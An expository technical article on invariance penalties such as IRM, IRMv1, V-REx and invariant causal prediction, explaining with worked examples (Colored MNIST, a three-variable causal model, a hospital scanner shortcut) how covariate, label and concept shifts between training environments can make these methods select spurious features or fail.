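# How the way training environments differ can defeat invariance penalties

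## Environments, kinds of shift and the penalties that look for invariance

An invariance penalty is a term that researchers add to a machine-learning model's training objective so that the model relies only on relationships that hold across several sources of training data. The aim is out-of-distribution generalization, which means performing well on data unlike the training data. Two well-known penalties are invariant risk minimization (IRM), from 2019, and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), from 2020. Both use differences between the sources to identify the relationships that hold across them. If those differences do not suit the penalty, the trained model can ignore a real cause of the label, rely on a shortcut, or make the same prediction for every input.

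### Colored MNIST

The standard illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) and uses MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random flip then changes a quarter of the labels, so even a classifier that recognises every digit can match the final label only 75% of the time. Each image is then coloured red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but these colours are swapped for 20% of the images in the first training set, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

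In training, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average and shape only 75%. At test, colour agrees 10% of the time. An ordinary network trained on both sets scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. (Colour and shape together allow at most 85% accuracy, so the network had also begun to memorize individual images.) A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, and one given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

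An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and label Y. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one test environment. The risk of a predictor f in environment e, written Rₑ(f), is its expected loss there. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, minimizes the average loss over the pooled data. A spurious feature is an input whose relationship to the label changes between environments, as colour's does. The goal is usually to minimize the worst-case risk, which is the largest Rₑ(f) over a family of environments much wider than the set used for training.

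Real environments may be places, periods, instruments or experimental conditions, and researchers have to keep the data from each one separate. The makers of MNIST deliberately mixed the digits of different writers, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that such shuffling destroys information about what is stable from writer to writer. Datasets for language-model reasoning do not come divided this way, so Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, construct environments from groups of logically equivalent problems.

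### Which part of the distribution changes

A joint distribution of inputs and label factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the distribution of the label given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of the inputs given the label. Researchers usually name a shift after the factor that changes, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models of student learning.

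- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. A clinic starts to see older patients, but a patient of a given age and history runs the same risk as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. An epidemic makes more people ill without altering the symptoms.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. Two companies file the same e-mail differently, one as spam and one as ordinary mail.

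Papers define concept shift differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* requires P(X) to stay fixed, while Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduced V-REx, allow P(X) and P(Y|X) to change at the same time. Colored MNIST fits only the wider definition, because both change. A red image of a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.92 in the first training environment, 0.96 in the second and 0.25 at test. The share of those digits that are red also changes, from 65% to 70% and then to 30%.

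The categories also overlap. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. A person with the symptom is ill with probability 0.9 if half the population is ill, but 0.5 if one person in ten is ill. This is a pure label shift, since P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, but it also changes P(Y|X) substantially.

Tasche (2026) defines covariate shift and label shift for labels of any type, including numbers as well as classes, in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*. Two distributions differ by covariate shift when the same function of the input gives the probability of any set of labels in both, and by label shift when the same function of the label gives the probability of any set of inputs in both. Tasche also treats the case where the ratio of the two distributions is a product h(X)·g(Y). This is a covariate shift if g is constant and a label shift if h is constant.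 Otherwise it amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

Colored MNIST lies outside even this combined class. The ratio from the first training environment to the second is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for images whose colour agrees with the label and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the rest. No function of the image multiplied by a function of the label produces that pattern, so reweighting by inputs and by labels cannot turn one environment into the other.

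Comparing P(Y|X=x) between environments makes sense only for inputs that can occur in both. The set of inputs that can occur in an environment is its support, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual measures of a shift in P(Y|X) become ill-defined when the supports differ. The definition of IRM likewise compares environments only where their representations overlap.

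### Causes, effects and a model with three variables

The factors of P(X,Y) describe the data but not the process that produced them. A structural causal model describes that process. It gives each variable an equation, called its mechanism, that computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are all independent, and there are no causal loops. To generate an example, we draw the noise and solve the equations in order from causes to effects. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged, so we can treat each environment as the result of a different intervention on a shared model. In Colored MNIST, the digit causes the label and the label causes the colour, and the environments differ only in the equation for colour. An input that is an effect of the label, like colour, is called anticausal.

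For calculation a smaller model is handier:

X1 = N1

Y = X1 + NY

X2 = Y + N2

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. N1, NY and N2 are independent normal noise terms with mean zero, and their variances may differ by environment. The model is based on an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which N1 and NY both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while N2 always has variance 1. Krueger and colleagues analyse a version in which the weights on the arrows, all 1 above, are adjustable.

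In the example with variances 10 and 20, the best linear prediction of Y from X1 alone has coefficient 1 in both environments. The best coefficient on X2 alone is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. When both inputs are used, the coefficients on X1 and X2 are 0.091 and 0.909 in the first environment, and 0.048 and 0.952 in the second. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on X2. If another environment changes the equation for X2, for instance by fixing X2 at a million, ERM's error has no useful bound. Of these regressions, only the one on X1 alone is unaffected by such a change. Whether a given penalty selects it depends on which of the three noise variances differs between the training environments.

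For a linear predictor f = a·X1 + b·X2 under squared error, the risk in any environment is

R(f) = (a + b − 1)² Var(N1) + (b − 1)² Var(NY) + b² Var(N2)

This follows from writing out f − Y in terms of the noise and adding the variances.

### Five things that can be equal

Let Φ(X) be a representation, a function of the inputs used to make the final prediction. "Invariant" can mean that environments share the same distribution of Y given Φ(X), mean of Y given Φ(X), risk of the predictor, distribution of Φ(X), or distribution of Φ(X) given Y. The table uses the three-variable model to show how much these criteria can disagree. In each row, all noise variances equal 1 in the first environment, and one rises to 4 in the second. The prediction is the value of Φ(X).

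| Φ(X) and prediction | Variance that changes | Y given Φ | Mean of Y given Φ | Risk | Φ | Φ given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | N1 | equal | equal | equal (1, 1) | differs | differs |
| X1 | NY | differs | equal | differs (1, 4) | equal | differs |
| X1 | N2 | equal | equal | equal (1, 1) | equal | equal |
| X2 | N1 | differs | differs | equal (1, 1) | differs | equal |

When the variance of N1 changes, X1 keeps its whole relationship to Y but spreads out itself, so a method that requires the same distribution of Φ(X) in every environment would reject the true cause. When the variance of NY changes, the average Y for a given X1 is still X1, but the scatter around it grows, and so does the risk. In the last row, predicting Y by X2 leaves an error of exactly N2 whatever changes upstream, so the risk stays at 1 while the best coefficient on X2 moves from 2/3 to 5/6. A method that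 checks only for equal risks would therefore accept this predictor even though the relationship between X2 and Y is unstable.

If the distribution of Y given Φ(X) is equal across environments, so is its mean. This is the only implication that always holds, though the reverse is also true when the label has two values, since the mean then fixes the distribution. By Bayes' rule, if P(Φ|Y) and P(Y) are both equal across environments, P(Y|Φ) must be too. P(Y) is the same in every Colored MNIST environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues grant that methods which match P(Φ|Y) could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM. The symptom example shows what goes wrong when P(Y) differs between environments.

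Matching P(Φ) is riskier. Suppose label 1 has frequency 1/2 in one environment and 9/10 in another, and the environments are otherwise identical. If Φ(X) has the same distribution in both, the predictor must output label 1 equally often in both. An accurate predictor in the first environment outputs label 1 half the time, so it can be right at most 60% of the time in the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues put this ceiling at 20%, but the predictor can be correct on the half of examples it labels 1 and on the tenth whose true label is 0.) Training on the first environment without matching would have done better.

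Methods differ in which of these they try to equalize. Adversarial domain adaptation targets P(Φ), and its conditional variant targets P(Φ|Y). Invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older statistical method with stricter assumptions about the environments, tests whether the whole distribution of prediction errors is equal. IRM targets the best predictor given Φ(X), and V-REx targets the risks. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) sorts newer methods similarly, including RDM (2024), which matches distributions of risks.

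### IRM and IRMv1

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ and a classifier w that acts on it, written w∘Φ. It then solves a constrained problem:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, w minimizes Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′

Minimizing the sum over the training environments keeps the predictor accurate. The constraint means that giving any environment its own classifier on top of Φ would not lower the loss there. Under squared error, this means that the mean of Y given Φ(X) is the same across environments wherever they overlap. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives the condition for unrestricted w as independence between Y and the environment given Φ(X). Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's four authors, also writes in that paper that there was limited evidence that IRM was a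 better alternative to ERM.

In Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps only colour fails the constraint because the probability that a red image has label 1 is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, and one classifier cannot output both. A representation that keeps only shape passes because the label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. Colour would also pass if the loss only counted mistakes, since "red means 1" would then be the best rule based on colour in both environments.

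The constraint is hard to optimize, because each candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between w and each environment's best classifier. That breaks down at exactly the wrong place. If the representation contains X2 multiplied by a small factor c, the best classifier compensates with a huge weight, which grows without limit as c approaches zero, and at c = 0, the value they wanted, the penalty jumps. They switched to a measure of how far w is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum. Then they absorbed the classifier into Φ, which left only a fixed multiplier w = 1. The result is IRMv1:

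minimize Σₑ ( Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ) over Φ, with the gradient ∇ taken in w at w = 1

Φ now outputs the prediction itself. The gradient shows whether scaling all predictions by a common factor would lower the risk in environment e, and λ sets how heavily a nonzero gradient is penalized. With squared error, the gradient is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), where E is the average within the environment.

In Colored MNIST, the best colour rule on the pooled data gives probability 0.85 to the label that usually goes with the colour. This is too confident for the first environment, where the gradient is +0.087, and not confident enough for the second, where it is −0.087. The gradients sum to zero, which is why ERM learns this rule. The penalty adds their squares instead, which gives 0.015. A shape rule with probability 0.75 has zero gradient in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

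IRMv1 checks much less than IRM requires, because it tests only whether rescaling a classifier's output would improve it, which is one of many possible improvements. Predicting zero for every input also makes the gradient, and therefore the penalty, zero on any data, so only the risk term discourages it.

### V-REx

V-REx dispenses with the representation and compares the risks directly:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β · Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ)) over θ

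Here θ stands for the model's parameters, m for the number of training environments, Var for the variance of the m risks and β for the weight of the penalty. When β = 0, the objective is the same as that of ERM, apart from how environments of different sizes are weighted. As β grows without limit, only predictors with exactly equal risks across the training environments remain acceptable.

The colour rule with probability 0.85 has cross-entropy risks of 0.51 and 0.34, a sum of 0.85 and a variance of 0.0075. The shape rule has risk 0.56 in both environments, a sum of 1.12 and no variance. The colour rule therefore has a lower penalised loss than the shape rule until the penalty weight β reaches about 37. The real threshold is higher, because a model can reduce its penalty by using colour to make less confident predictions. In a search over settings for variants of Colored MNIST, Krueger and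 colleagues tried penalty weights from 100 to a million. On the original task, their V-REx network scored 71.5% in training and 68.7% at test, close to IRM.

The "extrapolation" in the name comes from allowing negative weights when mixing the training environments. Robust optimization minimizes the worst risk over ordinary mixtures, which gives no protection outside the range the environments span. Krueger and colleagues extended that range by allowing negative weights. With two risks R₁ < R₂, a weight of −1 on the smaller and 2 on the larger gives 2R₂ − R₁, the risk of an imagined environment as far beyond the second as the second is beyond the first. If the risks are equal, extrapolating in this way doesn't raise them, and the variance penalty proved a simpler and more stable way to make them equal.

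IRMv1 and V-REx treat noise that no predictor can remove differently. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expresses both penalties in a model with a single effective coefficient, where each environment's loss is a constant plus terms that depend on the coefficient. The constant is the risk of a predictor that always outputs zero. It drops out of the IRMv1 gradient but stays in the V-REx variance unless it is the same in every environment.

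Two rows of the table show the disagreement. For the prediction X1, with the variance of NY at 1 and 4, the IRMv1 penalty is zero while the variance of the risks is 2.25. For the prediction X2, with the variance of N1 at 1 and 4, the variance of the risks is zero while the IRMv1 gradient is 2 in each environment. Neither penalty can be judged without knowing how the environments differ, so for each kind of difference we need to ask what each penalty selects.

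## What causal methods first assumed about how environments differ (2012–2018)

The idea of invariance in IRM and V-REx comes from causal inference. Unlike them, the earlier method ICP can return the result that no set of inputs satisfies its assumptions.

### The direction of cause and effect

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argued that the causal direction determines which conditional distribution should stay fixed when the data change. It assumed that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

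If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which should stay the same when the distribution of X changes, a situation called covariate shift. If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y). For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces much the same image however often people write sevens. But P(Y|X) changes with the label frequencies, as in the symptom example. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), a later account of this work, many classifiers seemed to solve anticausal problems like this one. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) repeats the conclusion that conditional distributions should be invariant only in the causal direction.

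An example adapted from the 2012 paper shows the asymmetry. Let X = Y + N, where Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and N is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The mean of X given Y is Y + 0.25, whatever the distribution of Y. The mean of Y given X is a line with kinks at X = 0.5 and X = 1. If Y ranges from 0 to 2 instead, the upper kink moves to X = 2.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the premise indirectly. If X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model learn to predict Y. They might help in the anticausal direction, where Y causes X. The team used their own judgement to sort published results by causal direction. Unlabelled inputs lowered the error on all seven anticausal or confounded regression datasets (p = 0.016, the smallest value the test can give for seven datasets), but gave no significant gain on the nine causal ones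 (p = 0.65). This fits the premise, but the samples are small, and the comparison doesn't test whether P(Y|X) stays fixed between environments.

The 2012 paper also covers a weaker kind of invariance. Suppose Y = φ(X) + N, where the function φ is the same in two datasets but the noise N is not. Schölkopf and colleagues proposed fitting one φ to both datasets and requiring the residuals, the actual values of Y minus the predicted ones, to be independent of X within each dataset separately. This allows the noise level to differ between datasets, which ICP does not.

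### How ICP works

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used invariance to search for causes. ICP goes through every set of inputs, including the empty set:

1. Regress Y on the inputs in the set, pooling the data from all environments, and compute the residuals. For the empty set, the prediction is simply the mean of Y.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment, and reject the set if they do not.
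3. Return the inputs that belong to every accepted set.

This is the faster of two versions. The slower one fits the regression on all environments but one and checks its predictions on the one left out.

At a 5% significance level, ICP returns only true causes with probability at least 95%. ICP intersects all the sets of variables that its test accepts, and the test accepts the set of true causes with probability at least 95%. When it does, the intersection contains only true causes, whatever errors the test makes on other sets.

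The guarantee rests on one equation for Y, a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, and on four assumptions about it:

- No environment intervenes on Y.
- The noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment.
- The model class is correct, which here means that the relationship is linear.
- No hidden variable influences both Y and its observed causes.

The distribution of the inputs may change in any way, and the user need not know which inputs an environment altered. The user can even split a single dataset into environments, provided the splitting variable is not an effect of Y. Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more than ten miles away, and looked for causes of completing a degree. ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of inputs. Test scores and having a father without a college degree were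 the only inputs with a significant effect.

The three-variable model from the previous section, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, shows what ICP does when one noise variance rises from 1 to 4 and the others stay at 1. For each test, the table gives the value in both environments of the quantity that determines the result, assuming unlimited data.

| Inputs in the set | N1 changes | NY changes | N2 changes |
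|---|---|---|---|
| None | reject (variance of Y 2, 5) | reject (variance of Y 2, 5) | accept (variance of Y 2, 2) |
| X1 | accept (residual variance 1, 1) | reject (residual variance 1, 4) | accept (residual variance 1, 1) |
| X2 | reject (coefficient 2/3, 5/6) | reject (coefficient 2/3, 5/6) | reject (coefficient 2/3, 1/3) |
| X1 and X2 | accept (coefficients all 1/2) | reject (coefficient on X2 1/2, 4/5) | reject (coefficient on X2 1/2, 1/5) |
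| ICP returns | X1 | nothing | nothing |

When N1 changes, ICP accepts a set that contains X2, an effect of Y, but removes X2 when it intersects the accepted sets. When NY changes, ICP rejects every set, including the true cause. It also rejects every set in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues with variances 10 and 20.

A penalty gives no such signal, because some predictor always has the lowest penalised loss. When NY changes, a strong enough V-REx penalty selects X2, whose risk stays the same.

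### How far the empty answer can be relied on

An empty answer from ICP can mean several things, and interpreting it requires the list of accepted sets. When N2 changes, ICP accepts the empty set because the distribution of Y stays the same, so the data give no information about Y's causes. When NY changes, ICP rejects every set, which is evidence against the assumptions. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) defines the answer as empty in that case too. The paper also describes another kind of empty answer, from a search for causes of national fertility rates with continents as environments. ICP accepted three sets that had no input in common. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, while the other two contained infant mortality, which is closely correlated with it. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report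 the smallest groups of inputs that overlap with every accepted set. One such group consisted of the two mortality rates, so at least one of them should be a cause if the assumptions hold.

When an assumption is violated, ICP can still return a non-empty set. Peters and colleagues say that it returns the empty set if every set violates invariance and the test has maximal power to detect this, but real tests have less power. When NY changes and each environment has 100 examples, the residual variances in the pooled regression on X2 are 0.70 and 0.85. The fast test at the 5% level misses this difference about 94% of the time. It nearly always rejects X1 alone and the empty set, where the differences are much larger. ICP therefore returns X2, an effect of Y, in roughly nine runs out of ten. This still happens in about three runs out of ten with 1,000 examples per environment, and becomes rare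 only at around 3,000.

ICP can return a wrong set even when its tests make no errors. In an example from Peters and colleagues, X2 is the only observed direct cause of Y, but a hidden cause of Y is connected to X2. ICP rejects X2 alone but accepts two sets, X1 alone and X1 with X2. It therefore returns X1, the only variable in both, although X1 affects Y only indirectly. They prove that any variable ICP wrongly returns is still an indirect cause of Y if the data are faithful, meaning that no variables are independent merely because separate influences happen to cancel. Under the same condition, ICP accepts no set if the environments include a direct intervention on Y.

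This result can fail when changes between environments cancel out. Suppose the variance of NY rises from 1 to 4 as before, but the equation for X2 also changes from Y + N2 to 1.3Y + N2, and the variance of N2 rises from 1 to 1.3. The regression of Y on X2 then has coefficient 2/3 and residual variance 2/3 in both environments. Every other set of predictors fails the invariance test, so ICP returns X2 however much data there is. Such an exact balance is unlikely to occur by chance.

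A wrong model class can have the same effect. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give this example, in which the environments shift the mean of X1 and every noise term has variance 0.5:

Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + NY

X2 = 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + N2

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = X1² + NY + N2, so Y = X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.5·(NY − N2). The last term is independent of both inputs and has variance 0.25 in every environment, so a linear regression on X1 and X2 passes. The regression on X1 alone fails, because the best straight line through a curve depends on where the data lie. Linear ICP therefore returns both inputs, including X2, which is an effect of Y.

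The method from Peters and colleagues did better in simulations than these examples suggest. Its rate of false selections stayed at or below 5% in all 100 settings, even though the interventions could include Y. The rate reached 40% or more for every other method they tested. But most of the simulated interventions changed at least a third of the variables at once, which makes it harder for a wrong set to pass.

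They also applied ICP to measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, with normal yeast as one environment and strains lacking a single gene as the other. Because they expected some assumptions to fail, they made a prediction for a gene only if at least one set had a p-value above 0.1. The fast version found eight cause-and-effect pairs, of which six (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. With the cutoff lowered to 0.01, it found 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. The slower version was more accurate at the lower cutoff, with six of seven pairs correct rather than three of four, so the benefit of the higher cutoff is uncertain. The higher cutoff would seldom help in the 100-example case above, where the p-value for X2 usually exceeds 0.1.

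### Nonlinear ICP

Heinze-Deml and colleagues dropped the assumption of linearity. Their version accepts a set S if Y is independent of the environment given the inputs in S. The environment may also be a continuous variable, such as time. The other assumptions remain, including that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment, because a change in the noise level makes Y depend on the environment even given its true causes.

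The difficulty is the test, because no test of conditional independence works for every kind of relationship. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six approaches, each with its own blind spots. One compares how well a model predicts Y with and without knowing the environment. This approach cannot detect a change in noise variance alone, so it would keep the true causes in that case. Another fits a single nonlinear model to the pooled data and compares the residuals. Suppose Y = 2X + N in one environment and Y = −X + N in the other, with X symmetric around zero and equal amounts of data. The pooled slope is 0.5, the residuals are 1.5X + N and −1.5X + N, and these have the same distribution. The test accepts X although its effect has changed sign. (The published example also shrinks the noise in the second environment to 0.3N, but with equal amounts of data the residual variances would then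 differ.)

A version of this residual test that compares means and variances still did best or nearly best across their simulations. False selections stayed close to or below 5% for all six approaches, but they often returned incomplete sets. The average overlap with the true set, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.4, and only about 0.1 for a variable with three causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues caution that the low error rate can hide mistakes, because a test may reject the true causes too often and still be counted as correct when it returns an empty set. For one variable, more data made the results worse because the tests began to detect small errors in the fitted curves.

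### Bayesian versions

Two methods from 2025 replace the accept-or-reject step with probabilities. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) gives each environment its own regression coefficients and assumes that each input's coefficients come from a common distribution. An input counts as an invariant cause if its coefficient is clearly nonzero and barely varies between environments. The method fits all the inputs at once instead of searching through every possible set of them, and the number of sets doubles with each added input.

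Madaleno and colleagues keep the assumption that the equation and noise for Y are the same everywhere, but their criterion compares only coefficients. If X1 were the only input, it would therefore pass even if the variance of NY changed. Fitting all inputs together has a drawback, though. When only N1 changes in the three-variable model, the joint regression has coefficients of 1/2 on X1 and X2 in both environments, so both inputs meet the criterion, whereas ICP returns only X1.

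Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead compute a probability for each set of inputs z:

P(z | data) ∝ P(z) · ∏ g(y|x_z) / pₑ(y|x_z)

The product runs over all examples, g is the distribution of Y given the chosen inputs in the pooled data, and pₑ is the corresponding distribution in the example's own environment. The ratio is 1 if the environments agree, and the product shrinks as they diverge. An approximate version of the method handled 6,169 yeast genes without first narrowing them down. The method relaxes ICP's requirement that a set pass a test, but it is still guaranteed to find the right set only if exactly one invariant set exists.

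Wu and colleagues show that if no set is invariant, the probability concentrates on the set that comes closest, so the method loses the warning that ICP can give. For the three-variable model with a changing NY, the average log-ratio lost per example, using linear Gaussian fits, is 0.021 for X2, 0.051 for the empty set, 0.061 for both inputs and 0.112 for X1. With equal prior probabilities and enough data, the method would become almost certain of X2, an effect of Y, and would rank the true cause, X1, last.

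Changes in noise can also help identify causes. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) keeps every causal function fixed and lets the environments rescale the noise of every variable, including Y. Data from a base environment and two sufficiently different others then determine the whole causal graph, even when the functions are nonlinear. The proof requires Gaussian noise, an invertible map from the noise terms to the variables, and no hidden common causes.

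## Label frequencies that differ when the label causes the inputs (2019–2021)

ICP looks for causes of the label, but in many prediction problems, such as predicting a disease from its symptoms, none of the inputs causes the label. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that a predictor restricted to causes of the label would then have no inputs. Krueger and colleagues write in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that label shift is a more sensible assumption than covariate shift for such problems.

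### Why no representation satisfies IRM

Let π be the frequency of label 1 in an environment, also called the label prior. For any value φ of a representation Φ(X), Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of label 1:

log [P(Y=1|φ) / P(Y=0|φ)] = log [P(φ|Y=1) / P(φ|Y=0)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

If P(X|Y) is the same in every environment, P(φ|Y) is too, because Φ is a function of X. The first term on the right therefore stays the same while the second changes with the prior, so the log-odds differ between environments at every value of φ that both classes can produce.

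*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that, with two classes, a representation φ satisfies IRM if and only if P(Y=1|φ) is the same across environments wherever they overlap. When label frequencies differ, φ can meet this condition only if it determines Y without error, which makes the log-odds infinite and the prior irrelevant. Even a constant representation fails, because the probability of label 1 given a constant is π, which differs between environments. IRM therefore has no solution unless the inputs determine the label perfectly.

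For example, let X given Y be normal with variance 1 and mean +1 for label 1 or −1 for label 0. Label 1 has frequency 0.5 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. The log-odds of label 1 are 2x in the first environment and 2x + 2.20 in the second, so a case with x = 0 has label 1 with probability 0.5 or 0.9. The best rule in each environment predicts label 1 when x is above a threshold, but the threshold differs:

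| Rule | Threshold on x | Error at prior 0.5 | Error at prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at prior 0.5 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| ERM on equal amounts of data from both | −0.42 | 18.0% | 9.8% |
| Best at prior 0.9 | −1.10 | 27.9% | 7.0% |
| Always predict label 1 | none | 50% | 10% |

At prior 0.9, the threshold of 0 does worse than ignoring x and predicting label 1 every time.

IRMv1, which tests only rescaling, is more permissive here. Under logistic loss, a score f gives label 1 the probability σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes is

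(1 − π) · E[σ(f)·f | Y=0] − π · E[(1 − σ(f))·f | Y=1]

The all-zero score also has zero penalty here, although its probability of 1/2 is wrong on average when π = 0.9. As Arjovsky and colleagues expected, the risk term discards it, because the score 2x also has zero penalty in both environments and its risk is lower (0.356 instead of 0.693). The penalty of 2x is zero because the two classes are mirror images. With less symmetric classes, the first term of the log-odds formula would need an added constant to get zero penalty. IRMv1 thus accepts 2x, a reasonable predictor that IRM rules out.

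V-REx leads to the same score for a different reason. If r₀ and r₁ are the average losses on the two classes, the risk in an environment is (1 − π)r₀ + πr₁. Two environments with different priors have equal risks only if r₀ = r₁, and the best predictor that satisfies this is 2x. Its threshold of 0 gives an error of 15.9% at every prior. Any other threshold raises the error on one of the classes, so no fixed threshold has a lower worst-case error across all priors. At prior 0.9, the error is nine percentage points higher than it would be with the best threshold for that prior, but choosing that threshold requires knowing the prior.

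### A shortcut that looks invariant

Label shift can also lead IRM to accept a spurious feature. Suppose a hospital tends to use its portable scanner for ill patients. Let z = 1 mean that a scan came from the portable scanner, and let x be the measurement from the previous example, which doesn't depend on the scanner once the patient's condition is known. In the first environment, half the patients are ill and half the scans come from the portable scanner. A patient is ill with probability 0.8 if z = 1 and 0.2 if z = 0. A second environment contains records from the same hospital, sampled so that 90% of the scans come from the portable scanner.

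Sampling by scanner leaves P(Y|z) and P(x|Y) unchanged, but it raises the share of ill patients from 50% to 74%. In the last column of the table, the second environment's records are weighted so that both labels count equally.

| Quantity | First environment | Second environment | Second, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1) | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| P(z=1 given Y=1) | 0.8 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| P(z=1 given Y=0) | 0.2 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
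| P(Y=1 given z=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.584 |
| P(Y=1 given z=0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.081 |
| P(Y=1 given x=0) | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

Without the weights, IRM accepts z, whose relationship to the label depends on one hospital's habits, and rejects x alone. It also accepts x and z together, because the log-odds given both are 2x plus or minus 1.39 in each environment. This combined rule is the most accurate one that passes, with an error of 11.2% in both environments. If a hospital assigns scanners at random and half its patients are ill, the combined rule's error is 21.2%, while the error of the rule based on x alone stays at 15.9%. If a hospital uses the portable scanner mainly for healthy patients, so that the two probabilities of illness swap, the combined rule's error rises to 31.3%.

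Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* They study methods that lack ready-made environments and split one dataset into groups using a known spurious feature, the label or both. They assume that the stable and spurious features are independent given the label. Within each class, the output of a predictor that ignores the spurious feature then has the same distribution in every group. If label frequencies differ between groups, Bayes' rule implies that P(Y|f(X)) also differs, unless the predictor determines the label perfectly. IRM aims for P(Y|f(X)) to be the same in every group, so apart from that exception, its condition excludes the predictors it is meant to find.

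Label frequencies can differ greatly between groups in practice. Chen and colleagues examined MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for deciding whether the first sentence implies the second. EIIL, an existing method for constructing groups, produced one group with 2.87 examples of label 0 for each example of label 1, and another with 0.17. For a stable representation, these ratios alone would make the odds of a label differ between the groups by a factor of 17. The problem doesn't appear in the two-colour version of Colored MNIST because its labels are balanced.

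Chen and colleagues propose weighting the examples so that every group has the same label proportions. In the scanner example this reverses both decisions, so z now fails the test and x passes. Computing the weights requires only the training labels, not data from the target environment, where the model will be used. The full method also changes how the groups are chosen, making the spurious prediction independent of the label within each one. It outperformed EIIL with IRMv1, V-REx and two other penalties on image and language tasks. That comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because both the groups and the weights changed. However, an ablation study, which removes components one at a time, found that each contributed.

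### Matching the distribution of representations

Domain adaptation uses labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from a target environment to predict the target's labels. A common approach is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). One part of the network learns to identify the environment from the representation Φ(X), and the rest learns a representation that makes this impossible while still predicting the source labels. If training succeeds, P(Φ(X)) is the same in both environments.

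Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this has a cost when label frequencies differ. Let ε_S and ε_T be the error rates in the source and target. Let d(Y) be the distance between the two label distributions, and d(Φ) the distance between the two distributions of the representation. Then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d(Y) − d(Φ))²

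Here d, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. The theorem assumes two classes, labels that are an exact function of the inputs in each environment, and a single classifier applied to the representation in both environments. It also requires d(Y) to be at least d(Φ). The bound still holds when each environment has its own feature extractor.

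The proof has three steps:

1. The predictions are a function of the representation, so the distance between the predicted label distributions in the two environments is at most d(Φ).
2. Within an environment, the distance between the predicted and true label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. By the triangle inequality, d(Y) is at most d(Φ) + √ε_S + √ε_T. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

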